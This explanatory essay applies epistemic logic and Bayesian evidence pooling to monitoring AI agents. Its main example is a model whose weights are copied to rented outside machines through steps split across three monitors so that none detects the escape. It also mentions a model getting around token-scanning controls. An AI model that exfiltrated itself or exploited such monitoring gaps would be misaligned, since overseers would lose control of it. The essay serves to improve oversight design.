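# Distributed Knowledge and Collective Obligation in Multi-Agent AI Monitoring

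## The problem: a hazard that no single monitor can see

A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone with all its members' information would know it, even if no member does. Computer scientists began using the idea in the 1980s to reason about networks of machines. Collective obligation, a concept from moral philosophy, is what a group ought to do, which may differ from what each member ought to do. Both ideas apply to the monitoring of AI systems, where several people and programs each watch part of what the systems do, and a danger may be visible only when someone combines their observations.

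Suppose a company runs an AI agent, an AI model that plans and carries out tasks by itself with software tools. Three monitors watch it. Monitor A detects only whether the agent has rented computing from an outside provider. Monitor B detects only whether a large transfer has left the company's network. Monitor C detects only whether anything has opened the files that hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run a copy of it. The hazard is that a copy of the model is now on machines outside the company's control. By stipulation, this hazard exists exactly when all three events have happened, and all three have. The copy has done no harm yet, and the company's staff could still have the rented machines shut down if somebody told them.

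No single monitor knows enough to report the hazard. Agents rent computing for ordinary jobs, so A's record looks routine. The transfer B saw could be the nightly backup, and engineers open the weights whenever they test the model, so C's record looks routine too. Even if A and B shared their observations, they would know only of a rental and a transfer, and the transfer could have been a customer's dataset. Ruling out every innocent explanation takes all three observations, so the hazard goes unreported even though each monitor has worked as its designers intended.

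### Who watches AI systems, and how much each can see

The example is artificial, but real monitoring work is divided in a similar way. In 2026, the monitors of AI systems include automated classifiers that check single messages or actions, AI models that read other models' transcripts, human reviewers, outside companies and regulators.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes several of these layers around a model that the company used internally for very long tasks. One was a scanner that looked for authentication tokens, which work as passwords between programs. After the model got around such controls, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the model's whole trajectory, the sequence of everything it has done so far. OpenAI did this because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to an outcome nobody would have approved. The monitor can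 pause the session and alert the user, who looks at the case and decides whether the work continues.

A trajectory monitor might well have caught the hazard in the three-monitor example if the agent had done everything in one session. The hazard is harder to catch when the steps are split across sessions, agents or companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, examines these cases according to how much governance the agents share. Even where one organisation governs every agent, the context and decisions behind a task may be scattered across many agents, with no single complete record. The agents may also act faster than human reviewers can follow.

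When agents from several organisations interact, each organisation logs its own side, and without shared infrastructure nobody can combine the logs. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap. A company can fully monitor its own agents and still miss the wider pattern they are part of. On the open internet, there may be no common authority. Regulators are even further removed and mostly depend on what companies report.

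Some of the limits on what each monitor can see are deliberate. Organisations have long given each role only the permissions it needs and split duties so that no one person can both start and approve an important action. Reid and colleagues recommend extending these practices to AI agents. They also warn that data passed between companies can lose the customer consent or confidentiality terms attached to it. A company may therefore have good reasons not to adopt the obvious remedy of showing every monitor everything.

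### What it can mean for a group to know

Whether the three monitors "know" of the hazard depends on what it means for a group to know something. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, starts with what an individual knows. A monitor knows a statement when the statement is true in every state of the world that the monitor cannot tell apart from the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with Zoe, who cannot see into her yard but has sharp hearing. A hen in the yard would always cluck, and a dog there would never bark. The yard contains a hen and no dog. Zoe knows there is a hen because she hears it, but she does not know there is no dog, because she would hear the same sounds if there were one.

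This is a demanding notion. It leaves no room for error, and nobody can know a falsehood.

A group can know a fact in several senses. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) arranges them in a hierarchy, in which each state implies all those below it. The strongest is common knowledge, in which everyone in the group knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Traffic lights depend on something like this, since a driver with a green light feels safe only if she believes the other drivers know the rule and expect her to know it. In a weaker state, everyone knows the fact, whatever they know about each other. In a still weaker one, at least one member knows it. The weakest is distributed knowledge, which a group has if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know the fact.

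The opening chapter of the standard textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1995) gives a simple example of distributed knowledge. Alice knows that Bob loves one of two women, Carol or Susan, while Charlie knows that it isn't Carol. Neither knows that Bob loves Susan, but they could find out by talking to each other. The chapter describes common knowledge as what "any fool" knows, a phrase it takes from the computer scientist John McCarthy, and distributed knowledge as what a "wise man" would know if he had complete knowledge of what each member of the group knows.

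These differences matter because they determine what a group can do. Suppose two children have mud on their foreheads, and each sees the other's mud but not her own. Both know that at least one of them is muddy, but neither can work out that she is muddy herself, however often somebody asks. Then their father tells them both that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that she is. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each has reasoned that if she were clean, the other would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time. Each child already knew what their father announced, but only after the announcement did she know that the other child knew it too.

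In the three-monitor example, the group is at the lowest level. It has distributed knowledge of the hazard, but no member knows of it individually. This depends largely on how the records are stored. Halpern and Moses point out that when processors share one memory and base their knowledge on its contents, all the levels are equivalent, whereas a group of processors with separate memories connected by a network can be at any level without reaching the next. Monitors with separate logs are like the networked processors.

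Halpern and Moses call the move up from distributed knowledge "fact discovery". Their example is a deadlock, in which each process in a computer system waits for another, so none can continue. Together, the processes hold the information that the system is deadlocked, but no part of the system knows it until a detection algorithm gathers that information. The three monitors lack such a step.

### What a monitor ought to do, and relative to what

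"Ought" is ambiguous too. The usual illustration comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). A doctor, Jill, has a patient, John, with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She can prescribe one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill has no way to tell which is which.

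Suppose that B is in fact the cure. In the objective sense of "ought", which concerns what would actually turn out best, Jill ought to prescribe B. In the evidence-relative sense, which concerns what she should do given the information she has, she ought to prescribe A. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, points out how strange it is that Jackson holds Jill ought to choose A even though she can be certain that it is not the objectively best choice. Jackson thinks a moral theory must include "a story from the inside of an agent", and Jill's story leaves out facts that she cannot access.

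Not everyone accepts this. Fred Feldman described a case with the same structure and insisted that the right act is the one that would in fact be best. Mason disagrees with him but concedes that the example by itself is not an argument. Other philosophers hold that both senses are legitimate and serve different purposes. For example, after John's treatment, Jill may say that B would have been the right drug, because she wants to learn from the case, while John may say that she was right to give him A, because he wants doctors who do not gamble.

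Those who side with Jackson also disagree among themselves. In *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, Kiesewetter separates views on which the agent's beliefs determine what she ought to do from views on which her evidence does, and places Jackson among the former. The difference matters for monitoring because a reviewer may have a damning log on file that she has never opened. The log doesn't affect what she ought to do on a belief-relative view, but it may change that a great deal on an evidence-relative view.

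In the objective sense, monitor A ought to raise the alarm, since the hazard is real and the staff could stop it. But A's only evidence is one rental of a common sort. Relative to that evidence, whether A ought to raise the alarm depends on how probable the hazard is given such a rental and how much harm a false alarm would do. An alarm at every rental might overwhelm the staff with false warnings.

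A's case also differs from Jill's because the information A lacks is in B's and C's records, whereas nothing in Jill's case suggests that anyone else could tell her which drug is the cure. If a colleague down the corridor knew which drug would kill John, most people would want to know why Jill had not asked. It is much less clear whether A is in the position of a doctor with such a colleague, since A has no idea that there is anything to ask about.

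### The argument for a collective duty

The case for saying that the three monitors together are under an obligation runs as follows.

1. The pooled information of the monitors shows that the hazard exists.
2. So the group knows of the hazard, in the sense of "know" that matters for duty.
3. A group that knows of a hazard and can avert it ought to avert it.

It would follow that the group ought to avert this one. Each step has its critics.

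Step 1 is true in the example by stipulation, but actual records are seldom so conclusive. All three events could happen without any hazard if, for instance, an authorised engineer opened the weights and sent them to rented machines for a legitimate test. Since the records can have an innocent explanation, pooling them only makes the hazard more probable. The records also may not concern the same agent. A may log a customer account, B a network address and C an employee's login, and someone has to establish that the three belong together. An analyst with all three records could also miss the connection. The standard logic of knowledge rules this out because it treats agents as logically omniscient, which means that they know everything that follows from what they know. *Introduction and Overview* admits that this assumption is unreasonable in general.

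Step 2, which moves from pooled information to group knowledge, is perhaps the most contested step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines distributed knowledge as what the group would know if its members shared everything, and in the example they have shared nothing. It is odd to hold people responsible for what they would have known. The definition also applies to any set of agents. Three firms that have never heard of one another have distributed knowledge of everything their records jointly imply. If distributed knowledge counted as group knowledge, everyone alive would together know who committed any crime that could be solved by pooling the witnesses' clues.

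A defender of the logic can reply that an outside observer ascribes this sort of knowledge for the purpose of analysis, and that the textbook ascribes it even to the wires in a computer. But that reply weakens step 2, since nobody thinks that wires have duties. Step 2 is more plausible when the monitors belong to a single organization. If the three monitors were the purchasing desk, the network team and the security office of one company, and the company later claimed that it had had no idea, the claim would sound unconvincing.

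Step 3 is easy to accept when the "group" is one person. When there are several, it is doubtful whether anything exists that can bear the duty. A company has procedures for making decisions and assigning tasks, but three monitors in three different firms may have none. It is also unclear in what sense the monitors "can avert" the hazard. They could if they talked, but one of them would have to start the conversation without knowing there was anything to discuss. For some responses, talking would not be enough, because the monitors would have to act at the same moment. Halpern and Moses prove that a group cannot carry out a simultaneous action unless it can attain common knowledge, and that it cannot attain common knowledge when communication is not guaranteed. The monitors would be far from having such knowledge.

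The ambiguity of "ought" also affects this argument. If step 3 concerns the objective ought, a group that can avert the hazard ought to do so whether or not it knows about it, and the first two steps are unnecessary. If step 3 concerns the evidence-relative ought, the argument depends on those steps to establish that the scattered records count as the group's evidence. Even if the argument were sound, its conclusion about the group would not settle what monitor A ought to do, because A would still have only a record of one rental that looks like all the others.

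## The distributed-knowledge operator

Logicians write D_G φ for "group G has distributed knowledge of φ", where φ can be any statement. *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2026) traces the idea, which is older than the notation, to economics, sociology and philosophy, where earlier writers used names such as "impersonal knowledge" and "undiscovered public knowledge". Halpern and Moses, who gave the standard formal definition, first called it "implicit knowledge" but renamed it because other papers used that phrase for something else.

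### States, and what each agent cannot tell apart

The semantics starts with a set of states, each a complete description of one way things might be. Each agent i has an indistinguishability relation ∼_i. If s ∼_i t, i has the same information in s as in t and cannot tell which of them is actual. This is an equivalence relation, so it divides the states into separate blocks, and the agent knows only which block contains the actual state. The formula K_i φ ("i knows φ") is true at s when φ is true at every state t with s ∼_i t.

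A group's relation is the intersection of its members' relations, so s ∼_G t holds when s ∼_i t holds for every member i. The group can tell two states apart if any one member can. D_G φ is true at s when φ is true in every state t with s ∼_G t, that is, in every state that no member can rule out. Halpern and Moses give an equivalent definition in terms of views, where an agent's view is the information it has at a given moment. D_G φ holds when an imaginary agent whose view consisted of all the members' views would know φ.

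Whoever builds the model has to decide whether an agent's view includes everything it has ever observed or only what is in its memory now, in which case the agent can forget. This choice can change whether the group has distributed knowledge. Suppose monitor A deletes its records after a week, and somebody opens the model's weights ten days after the rental. The group acquires distributed knowledge of the hazard on day ten if views include the whole past, but never does if they include only current records, because A's entry is deleted before C's exists.

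Halpern and Moses show that D_G obeys the same laws as individual knowledge, a system known as S5:

- Truth: D_G φ → φ. A group has distributed knowledge only of what is true.
- Distribution: D_G(φ → ψ) → (D_G φ → D_G ψ). Distributed knowledge includes its own logical consequences.
- Positive introspection: D_G φ → D_G D_G φ.
- Negative introspection: ¬D_G φ → D_G ¬D_G φ.
- Necessitation: if φ is true in every state, so is D_G φ.

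Two further laws connect groups of different sizes. If i is the only member of G, D_G is the same as K_i. If G is part of a larger group H, then D_G φ → D_H φ. This second law, called monotonicity, holds because an extra member can only remove states from the intersection, so the larger group has distributed knowledge of at least as much. Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, list these laws with the usual ones for K_i and note that the system is sound and complete, meaning that it proves exactly the formulas true in every such model.

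Monotonicity compares a group only with its own subgroups. In *Learning What Others Know*, Baltag and Smets add a way to compare any two groups. Group B knows at least as much as group C at a given state if C also leaves open every state that B leaves open. In one of their examples, with three agents and four states, no agent alone knows a certain fact, but any two have distributed knowledge of it. The three monitors' knowledge does not overlap in this way.

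### The three monitors over eight states

Each state is a string of three digits, one each for the rental, the transfer and the opening of the weights. A digit is 1 if its event has happened and 0 if not. This gives eight states, from 000 to 111. The hazard, h, is true only at 111, which is the actual state. A sees only the first digit, B only the second and C only the third.

| Whose observations | States left open at 111 | Knowledge of the hazard? |
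|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 101, 110, 111 | No |
| B | 010, 011, 110, 111 | No |
| C | 001, 011, 101, 111 | No |
| A and B | 110, 111 | No |
| A and C | 101, 111 | No |
| B and C | 011, 111 | No |
| A, B and C | 111 | Yes |

Each monitor leaves four states open, each pair leaves two, and all three together leave one. So D_G h is true if and only if G contains all three monitors. With n monitors of this kind, a group of k leaves 2^(n−k) states open, so nineteen monitors out of twenty would still leave two, and h would be false in one of them.

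The absence of a hazard is much easier to know. At 110, for example, C sees that nothing has opened the weights, so it knows by itself that there is no hazard. In each of the seven safe states, at least one monitor sees that its event did not happen, and it could tell the others that there is no hazard without learning anything from them. State 111 is the only one in which every monitor needs information from the other two to know whether there is a hazard.

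### What a monitor can know about the group's knowledge

One might hope that distributed knowledge could prompt a monitor to act. A doesn't know that there is a hazard, but perhaps A could know that the group knows of one, and sound the alarm on that basis. The axioms rule this out. The proof is a derivation made here from the laws above, for any agent i, any group G and any statement φ:

1. D_G φ → φ, by the truth law.
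2. K_i(D_G φ → φ), by necessitation, since line 1 is true in every state.
3. K_i D_G φ → K_i φ, by distribution for K_i.

If i knows that the group has distributed knowledge of φ, then i knows φ. So a monitor who does not know of the hazard cannot know that the group has distributed knowledge of it. In the table, for example, A cannot rule out 110, where there is no hazard and therefore no distributed knowledge of one.

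The proof does not assume that i belongs to G, so the result also covers an outside auditor or a regulator. Anyone who knows that the monitors' records jointly establish the hazard also knows of the hazard, and might as well report the hazard itself. For a member of the group, knowing φ is equivalent to knowing that φ is distributed knowledge in the group. If A knows φ, she knows that she knows it, and by monotonicity whatever she knows is distributed knowledge in any group that includes her.

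So no monitor can act on the knowledge that the group knows of the hazard. A monitor might still act on a suspicion, but its evidence would be inconclusive.

However, a monitor can know that the group's information would settle the question one way or the other. This result is also derived here, and it depends on both the axioms and the eight-state model.

1. Suppose all three events have happened. Each monitor knows that its own event has happened, and the three events together imply the hazard. Hakli and Negri, in *Proof Theory for Distributed Knowledge*, derive the rule needed for the next step: if the members' separate pieces of knowledge jointly imply a conclusion, the group has distributed knowledge of the conclusion. So D_G h.
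2. Suppose instead that at least one event has not happened. The monitor assigned to that event knows that it hasn't, and therefore knows that there is no hazard. By monotonicity, D_G ¬h.
3. One of these two cases holds in each of the eight states. So "D_G h or D_G ¬h" is true in every state, and by necessitation every monitor knows it.

The statement is even common knowledge among the monitors, because any fact true at every point of a system is common knowledge in that system, as Halpern and Moses note.

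A therefore knows that the three records contain the answer, but not what the answer is. If A has seen no rental, A already knows that there is no hazard and doesn't need to ask. If A has seen one, A can ask B, and needs to ask C only if B has seen a transfer.

This second result is more fragile than the first, which holds in every model. Using only these eight states assumes that A knows what B and C watch, that their instruments work, and what the hazard consists of. A real purchasing desk may know none of this. Suppose A is unsure whether C's monitor is switched on. The model then needs sixteen states, since each of the original eight can occur with the monitor on or off. Even if C's monitor is working, A cannot rule out a state in which it is off. In that state C learns nothing about the weights, so the pooled records would not distinguish 111 from 110. A therefore no longer knows that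 pooling would settle the matter, and the monitors have one less reason to talk, even though D_G h is still true.

### Exchanging statements or merging records

Unlike the intersection definition, the alternative full-communication definition describes how members might share their information. On this definition, φ is distributed knowledge if it follows logically from what the members individually know, as stated in ordinary epistemic logic, the language of plain facts and of who knows what. Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, explain why both definitions remain in use. Whatever counts as distributed knowledge under full communication also counts under intersection, and the two agree on some kinds of model. But members may hold information that this language cannot express. The intersection definition includes such information because members might point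 at the states they consider possible or merge their databases, while the full-communication definition excludes it.

The two definitions give different results in a small example. Suppose that monitor A holds a digit, 0 or 1, monitor B holds another, and a hazard exists exactly when the digits match. There are four possible states, and neither digit alone gives any information about the hazard. If the monitors compare digits, they know whether there is a hazard. But suppose they can communicate only through a reporting form that has words for "hazard" and for who knows what, but none for the digits. Each monitor can truthfully report not knowing whether there is a hazard, but both reports would be true in all four states, so they rule nothing out. The group therefore has distributed knowledge of whether there is a hazard under the intersection definition but not under the other.

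The original three monitors would do better with such a form, because each could report, "I cannot rule out a hazard." A monitor can truthfully report this only if it has seen its event, since otherwise it would know that there was no hazard. If all three report it, a reader who knows how the monitors work can conclude that the hazard exists. Whether a limited vocabulary is enough therefore depends on whether differences in the records lead to differences in what the monitors can report.

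Galimullin and Kuijer also ask whether each member contributes one statement or a possibly infinite set, whether members speak at once or in turn, and whether every member must learn φ or one is enough. The combinations that make sense give twelve definitions, which they prove fall into five groups, listed here from most to least demanding. The definitions in each row imply those in the rows below it, but none of those in the rows above.

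| What the members may share | Who must learn φ | Definitions |
|---|---|---|
| One statement each, at once or in turn | One member or all (equivalent) | 4 |
| Sets of statements, at once or in an ordinary infinite sequence | All members | 2 |
| Sets of statements, at once or in an ordinary infinite sequence | One member | 2 |
| Sets of statements, in sequences that may continue after infinitely many turns | One member or all (equivalent) | 2 |
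| Information without the use of language (intersection) | One member or all (equivalent) | 2 |

The full-communication definition belongs in the top row. The four definitions in that row are equivalent because a member who needs to hear from a colleague before concluding φ can instead offer a conditional, "if what you are about to tell me is true, then φ". She knows the conditional before anybody speaks, so taking turns adds nothing, and once everyone has heard it they can all conclude φ.

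The counterexamples that separate the first four rows all need infinite information. In one, agents a and b each know the truth values of a different infinite list of facts, and r is true exactly when the two lists match. They can establish r if each may share an infinite set of statements, but not if each may share only one finite statement, because it covers only finitely many entries. In another, only b knows whether r requires an even or an odd number of mismatches, and the language cannot express that rule. When a shares her list, b learns r, but both have already spoken, so a never learns it.

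Monitoring logs are finite. When a model has finitely many states, a single statement can always replace an infinite set of statements, so the first four rows become equivalent. For monitors, the twelve-way comparison therefore reduces to the difference between those rows and the last, or between filling in forms and merging records. In the eight-state example, even this difference disappears if the monitors have words for what they saw. A, B and C each make one report, everyone learns of the hazard, and all twelve definitions agree.

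For the order of speaking not to matter, every statement must also be read as a claim about how things stood before anyone spoke. Baltag and Smets warn that when announcements take effect one after another, an early one can leave a member unable to express information they could have expressed before, which prevents full pooling. They also note that writing down everything an agent knows may take an enormous formula, or may be impossible with any formula. Their logics therefore include a single action of sharing all one knows, for instance by giving a colleague access to one's database, though a monitor might not be permitted to grant such access.

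Under the full-communication definition, members also may not contribute statements that mention distributed knowledge. Without this restriction the definition would be circular, because φ could become distributed knowledge through a member contributing the statement that it is. Galimullin and Kuijer construct a six-state model in which the unrestricted definition is consistent both with the group having distributed knowledge of a fact and with the group lacking it.

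### What happens when the members actually pool

Ågotnes and Wáng show that a group can have distributed knowledge of a statement that some members could never come to know, however long they talked. For example, agents 1 and 2 can have distributed knowledge of "p is true, and agent 1 does not know p". Agent 1 cannot come to know this, because learning the first half would make the second half false. Textbooks often explain distributed knowledge as what the members would know if they talked, which is wrong for such statements.

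In the three-monitor example, the only state that every member of the group considers possible at 111 is one in which there is a hazard and A does not know it. So the group has distributed knowledge that "there is a hazard and A does not know of it". If the monitors pooled their records, A would learn of the hazard and the statement would become false. They could then all learn only that it used to be true. As Galimullin and Kuijer put it, distributed knowledge is backward-looking, in that it concerns how things were before the members combined their information. Ågotnes and Wáng suggest instead thinking of D_G as the knowledge of an outsider who has access to the members' information and whose learning changes nothing for them.

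To describe actual pooling they introduce another operator, R_G, which they call resolution. R_G φ means that φ is true after the members of G have shared all their information with each other. Evaluating it means changing the model. For every member of G, the intersection ∼_G replaces the member's own relation, everyone outside G keeps the relation they had, and one then checks whether φ is true at the same state of the new model. Two of the principles they prove are especially useful here:

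- R_G p ↔ p, for any basic fact p. Pooling does not change facts that are not about knowledge.
- R_G K_i φ ↔ D_G R_G φ, for any member i of G. A member knows φ after pooling exactly when the group had distributed knowledge beforehand that φ would be true after pooling.

Together these give R_G K_i h ↔ D_G h for a plain fact such as the hazard. So the textbook explanation is correct for plain facts and fails only for statements that are partly about what the members know. The equivalence also completes the argument about what each monitor can know. Every monitor knows that the group has distributed knowledge either of the hazard or of its absence, so every monitor knows that after pooling they would all know whether the hazard is present.

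Ågotnes and Wáng also prove that once all the agents have pooled their knowledge, distributed and common knowledge coincide. In the example, knowledge of the hazard would go directly from distributed, the bottom of Halpern and Moses's hierarchy, to common, the top. This is consistent with Halpern and Moses's theorem that a group cannot attain common knowledge of new facts when communication may fail, because R_G leaves out how the information travels and represents a complete exchange that succeeds for everyone at once. As with a closed meeting, outsiders can see that the exchange is taking place but not what the members learn in it. Monitors who send messages over an unreliable network have no guarantee of such an exchange.

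Partial meetings can leave some members uninformed. Suppose that at 111, A and B meet and pool what they know, and then B and C do the same. After the first meeting, A and B both still consider 110 and 111 possible. At the second, C supplies the last digit, so B and C learn of the hazard but A does not. If the meetings had happened in the opposite order, C would be the one who didn't know. A series of meetings that together include everyone therefore can't replace one meeting of the whole group unless someone reports back.

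In this version of the logic, A at least knows that B and C have met, so A can work out that B must now know whether there is a hazard, and can ask. Balbiani and colleagues instead assume that an agent does not notice exchanges she takes no part in, so their model has to track the history of exchanges as well as the facts, and each agent sees only part of that history. In their example, Anne knows p, Bill knows that p implies q, and Cath is aware of both these things. If Anne and Bill share their knowledge without Cath noticing, Cath still considers it possible that Anne does not know q. The participants also become less certain of each other, because if Anne then shares what she knows with Cath, Bill is unaware that Cath has learned anything.

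Some of the earlier principles fail in this setting. Under Ågotnes and Wáng's assumptions, an outsider who knows beforehand what a meeting would achieve knows afterwards that it has been achieved. Here, Cath knows beforehand that Anne would know q if Anne and Bill shared everything, but after they do so unnoticed, Cath still doesn't know that Anne knows q. When monitors in different firms exchange private messages, the other monitors are much closer to Cath's position than to that of someone watching a meeting-room door. A might go on treating the question as open long after B and C had settled it.

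### Members who reason imperfectly

The definitions so far assume that agents are logically omniscient and draw every conclusion that follows from their own ignorance. Crescenzi (2024), in *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection*, asks what a group can know when some members fall short of this. His opening example has two possible states and two people. Carol reasons perfectly but has no information about which state is actual. Bob recognises the first state whenever it occurs. In the second state, he does not know which it is. He could work it out, since he would have recognised the first, but he never draws that inference.

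When their relations are intersected, Carol and Bob together cannot find out which state they are in when they are in the second state. But if Bob tells Carol everything he knows and would know, she draws the inference he missed and can pass it back to him. The standard definition therefore understates what the group can learn here. Bob is like a program that flags every large transfer but treats a night without flags as uninformative. A colleague who understood the program could take the absence of flags as evidence that there had been no large transfer.

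Crescenzi considers agents with three levels of ability. Some realise both what they know and what they don't know, some realise only what they know, and some realise neither. Two agents with the same ability can still reach different conclusions from the same reports if one thinks each report through before combining them and the other combines them first. Ability and order of reasoning together give seven types of reasoner, and some pairs of types are incomparable because each can draw inferences that the other can't.

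His main result is that free communication lets a group learn as much as a single reasoner with everyone's initial information and the lowest type that ranks at least as high as every member's. If a member already has that type, one round of reports to that member is enough. Otherwise, the group has exactly two top reasoners, neither of whom can replace the other. Everyone reports to both, and the two reason from the reports and then exchange their conclusions. This second round can produce knowledge that no member could have reached from the initial reports alone. In a monitoring scheme, sending every log to one aggregator, the person or system assigned to combine the observations, may therefore not be enough, even if the logs are complete and the aggregator is the best reasoner in the group.

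None of this affects the eight-state calculation, because Crescenzi also proves that when every member's initial knowledge comes from an equivalence relation, as it does for the three monitors, plain intersection gives the right answer whatever the members' types. The failures he studies also differ from that of the analyst who has all three records and misses the connection, since even his weakest reasoners combine the facts they know and see what follows. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that their definition ignores computing power, and they suggest that it should account for this where knowledge has to match what an agent can actually do.

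Crescenzi's agents are also honest, share everything, and know only true things. Hakli and Negri point out that real databases contain errors and that agents may misreport on purpose, so a recipient should treat incoming information as claims rather than as knowledge. If one source reports a transfer and another denies it, merging the two records yields a contradiction, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Hakli and Negri propose storing each claim with its source. The recipient can then keep both reports, reason about what each source's claims would imply, and decide which to trust when more information arrives.

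## Combining evidence that falls short of knowledge

Real monitors rarely observe anything that rules out every harmless explanation. Most output a score, and a high score only makes a hazard more probable. An analysis of what these monitors can establish together therefore has to use probability instead of knowledge. Distributed knowledge is then the limiting case in which the pooled observations give every harmless explanation a probability of zero.

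### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule gives the change that an observation should make to the probability of a hazard. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the hazard exists divided by the probability that it does not:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the hazard exists than if it does not.

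Suppose the odds of a hazard are 1 to 1,000 before anyone looks. Monitors A, B and C now have imperfect detectors, each of which signals in 80% of hazards and 4% of harmless cases. A signal therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.04 = 20. When A's detector signals, the odds rise to 20 to 1,000, a probability of about 2%. If B's detector signals too, they rise to 400 to 1,000, or about 29%. If C's also signals, they reach 8,000 to 1,000, or about 89%.

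A detector's silence is also evidence, since it occurs in 20% of hazards and 96% of harmless cases, a ratio of about 0.21. The 29% figure is therefore right only for someone who has heard from A and B but not yet from C. If C reports that its detector stayed silent, the probability of a hazard falls to about 8%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent given a hazard and also given its absence. For someone who already knew whether there was a hazard, A's signal would then not change the probability of B's. All three detectors would signal in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of hazards and 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.04 of harmless cases, so the combined ratio would be 20 × 20 × 20. If B and C merely forward whatever A's detector shows, all three signals appear together in 80% of hazards and 4% of harmless cases, so the ratio is still 20 and the probability of a hazard is still 2%. An aggregator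 who mistook the copies for independent signals would put that probability at 89%.

AI monitors can share errors, so a group of them can provide less independent evidence than its size suggests. The best measurements come from panels of language models that judge other models' answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that six frontier models from several companies were worth about 1.9 independent votes on RewardBench, a standard test set for such judges. Using models from different companies did not help much, as the mean correlation between judges' errors was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Adding five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, raised the panel's worth to about 3.8 independent votes, because models shared fewer errors across the two groups than within them.

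*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that a panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single judge and that judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), shared errors are more common among models that are individually accurate, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. This complicates building a monitoring panel, because designers would naturally choose the most accurate models.

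These judges compare answers rather than watch for hazards, and effective votes do not convert exactly into likelihood ratios. Still, treating dependent signals as independent could cause a large error. If six monitors signalled and an aggregator multiplied six likelihood ratios of 20, prior odds of 1 to 1,000 would become 64,000 to 1 in favour of a hazard. If the six signals were worth only two independent ones, the odds would still be 5 to 2 against.

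### When to raise the alarm

Suppose the three monitors, whose signals are independent, check 1,000 hazards and 1,000,000 harmless cases. The company can alert its staff when at least one monitor signals, when at least two do, or only when all three do.

| Alarm when | Hazards caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one monitor signals | 992 | 115,264 | 0.9% |
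| At least two signal | 896 | 4,672 | 16% |
| All three signal | 512 | 64 | 89% |

Only the any-one rule works without pooling, since each monitor can raise the alarm by itself. Compared with that rule, requiring two signals misses 96 more hazards and avoids 110,592 false alarms, or 1,152 for each additional hazard missed. Requiring all three signals instead of two misses another 384 hazards and avoids another 4,608 false alarms, or 12 for each. The two-signal rule is therefore the best of the three when a missed hazard is between 12 and 1,152 times as bad as a false alarm. A company might well consider an escaped model more than 1,152 times as bad. The any-one rule would then be best, but only if the staff investigated more than 115,000 false alarms as carefully as the first few.

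Monitors that can't share their observations might try to compensate by lowering their thresholds, the scores at which they signal. Suppose each monitor's scores follow a bell curve in harmless cases and another of the same width, but centred higher, in hazards, with the curves spaced to match the 4% false alarm rate and 80% detection rate above. To catch 896 hazards alone, A would have to lower its threshold until it signalled in about 91,000 harmless cases, compared with 4,672 false alarms under the two-signal rule. Each signal would also be weaker evidence, about 10 times as likely in a hazard as in a harmless case instead of 20 times. If all three monitors did the same and each alerted the staff separately, there would be false alarms in about 249,000 cases.

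Lower thresholds perform so badly because A's score is the same for some hazards and some harmless cases. No threshold on A's score can separate these cases, but B's and C's scores often can.

### Sharing conclusions and sharing evidence

Monitors could also exchange conclusions, such as their estimates of the probability of a hazard. When their signals are independent given the hazard, exact estimates are enough to combine their evidence. A monitor that knows the odds started at 1 to 1,000 and receives A's estimate of 2% can calculate A's likelihood ratio, about 20, and multiply it by its own.

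In other cases, exchanging estimates can achieve nothing. Suppose the two monitors from the earlier example each hold one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other bit is, and the hazard now exists when the bits differ. A and B will each report a 50% chance of a hazard, whichever bit they have seen. They learn nothing from repeating these reports, although comparing their bits would show whether the hazard exists.

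Multiplying the ratios understates the evidence here, whereas it overstates the evidence when signals are copied. Each bit is equally probable with and without the hazard, so each has a ratio of 1, and their product is also 1. But the bits are not independent given the hazard, because B's bit is then always the opposite of A's. An aggregator who tested each monitor separately would conclude that both were uninformative.

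The two monitors do at least agree. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal, even if the two have different information. The proof starts from the set of states consistent with their common knowledge. The first person's possible observations divide this set into blocks. Her probability for the event must be the same in every block, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge, so it is also the probability of the event across the whole set. The same argument applies to the second person, whose blocks divide the same set differently. Both people therefore assign the event its probability conditional on only their common knowledge.

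In the two-bit example, common knowledge rules out none of the four combinations of bits, so the monitors agree on the 50% they started with. Aumann's theorem guarantees that two people will agree, but the figure they agree on may not use everything they have observed.

It is also not enough for each person to know the other's figure. Aumann's counterexample has four equally probable states, a, b, c and d. In monitoring terms, suppose the hazard exists in a and d, and the actual state is a. Monitor 1 can tell only whether the state is in the pair a, b or the pair c, d, so it gives the hazard a probability of 1/2. Monitor 2 can tell only whether the state is d. Having ruled out d, it gives the hazard a probability of 1/3. Each monitor knows the other's figure, but monitor 2 does not know that monitor 1 knows monitor 2's figure. As far as monitor 2 can tell, the state may be c. In that case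 monitor 1 could not rule out d, where monitor 2 would be certain of the hazard.

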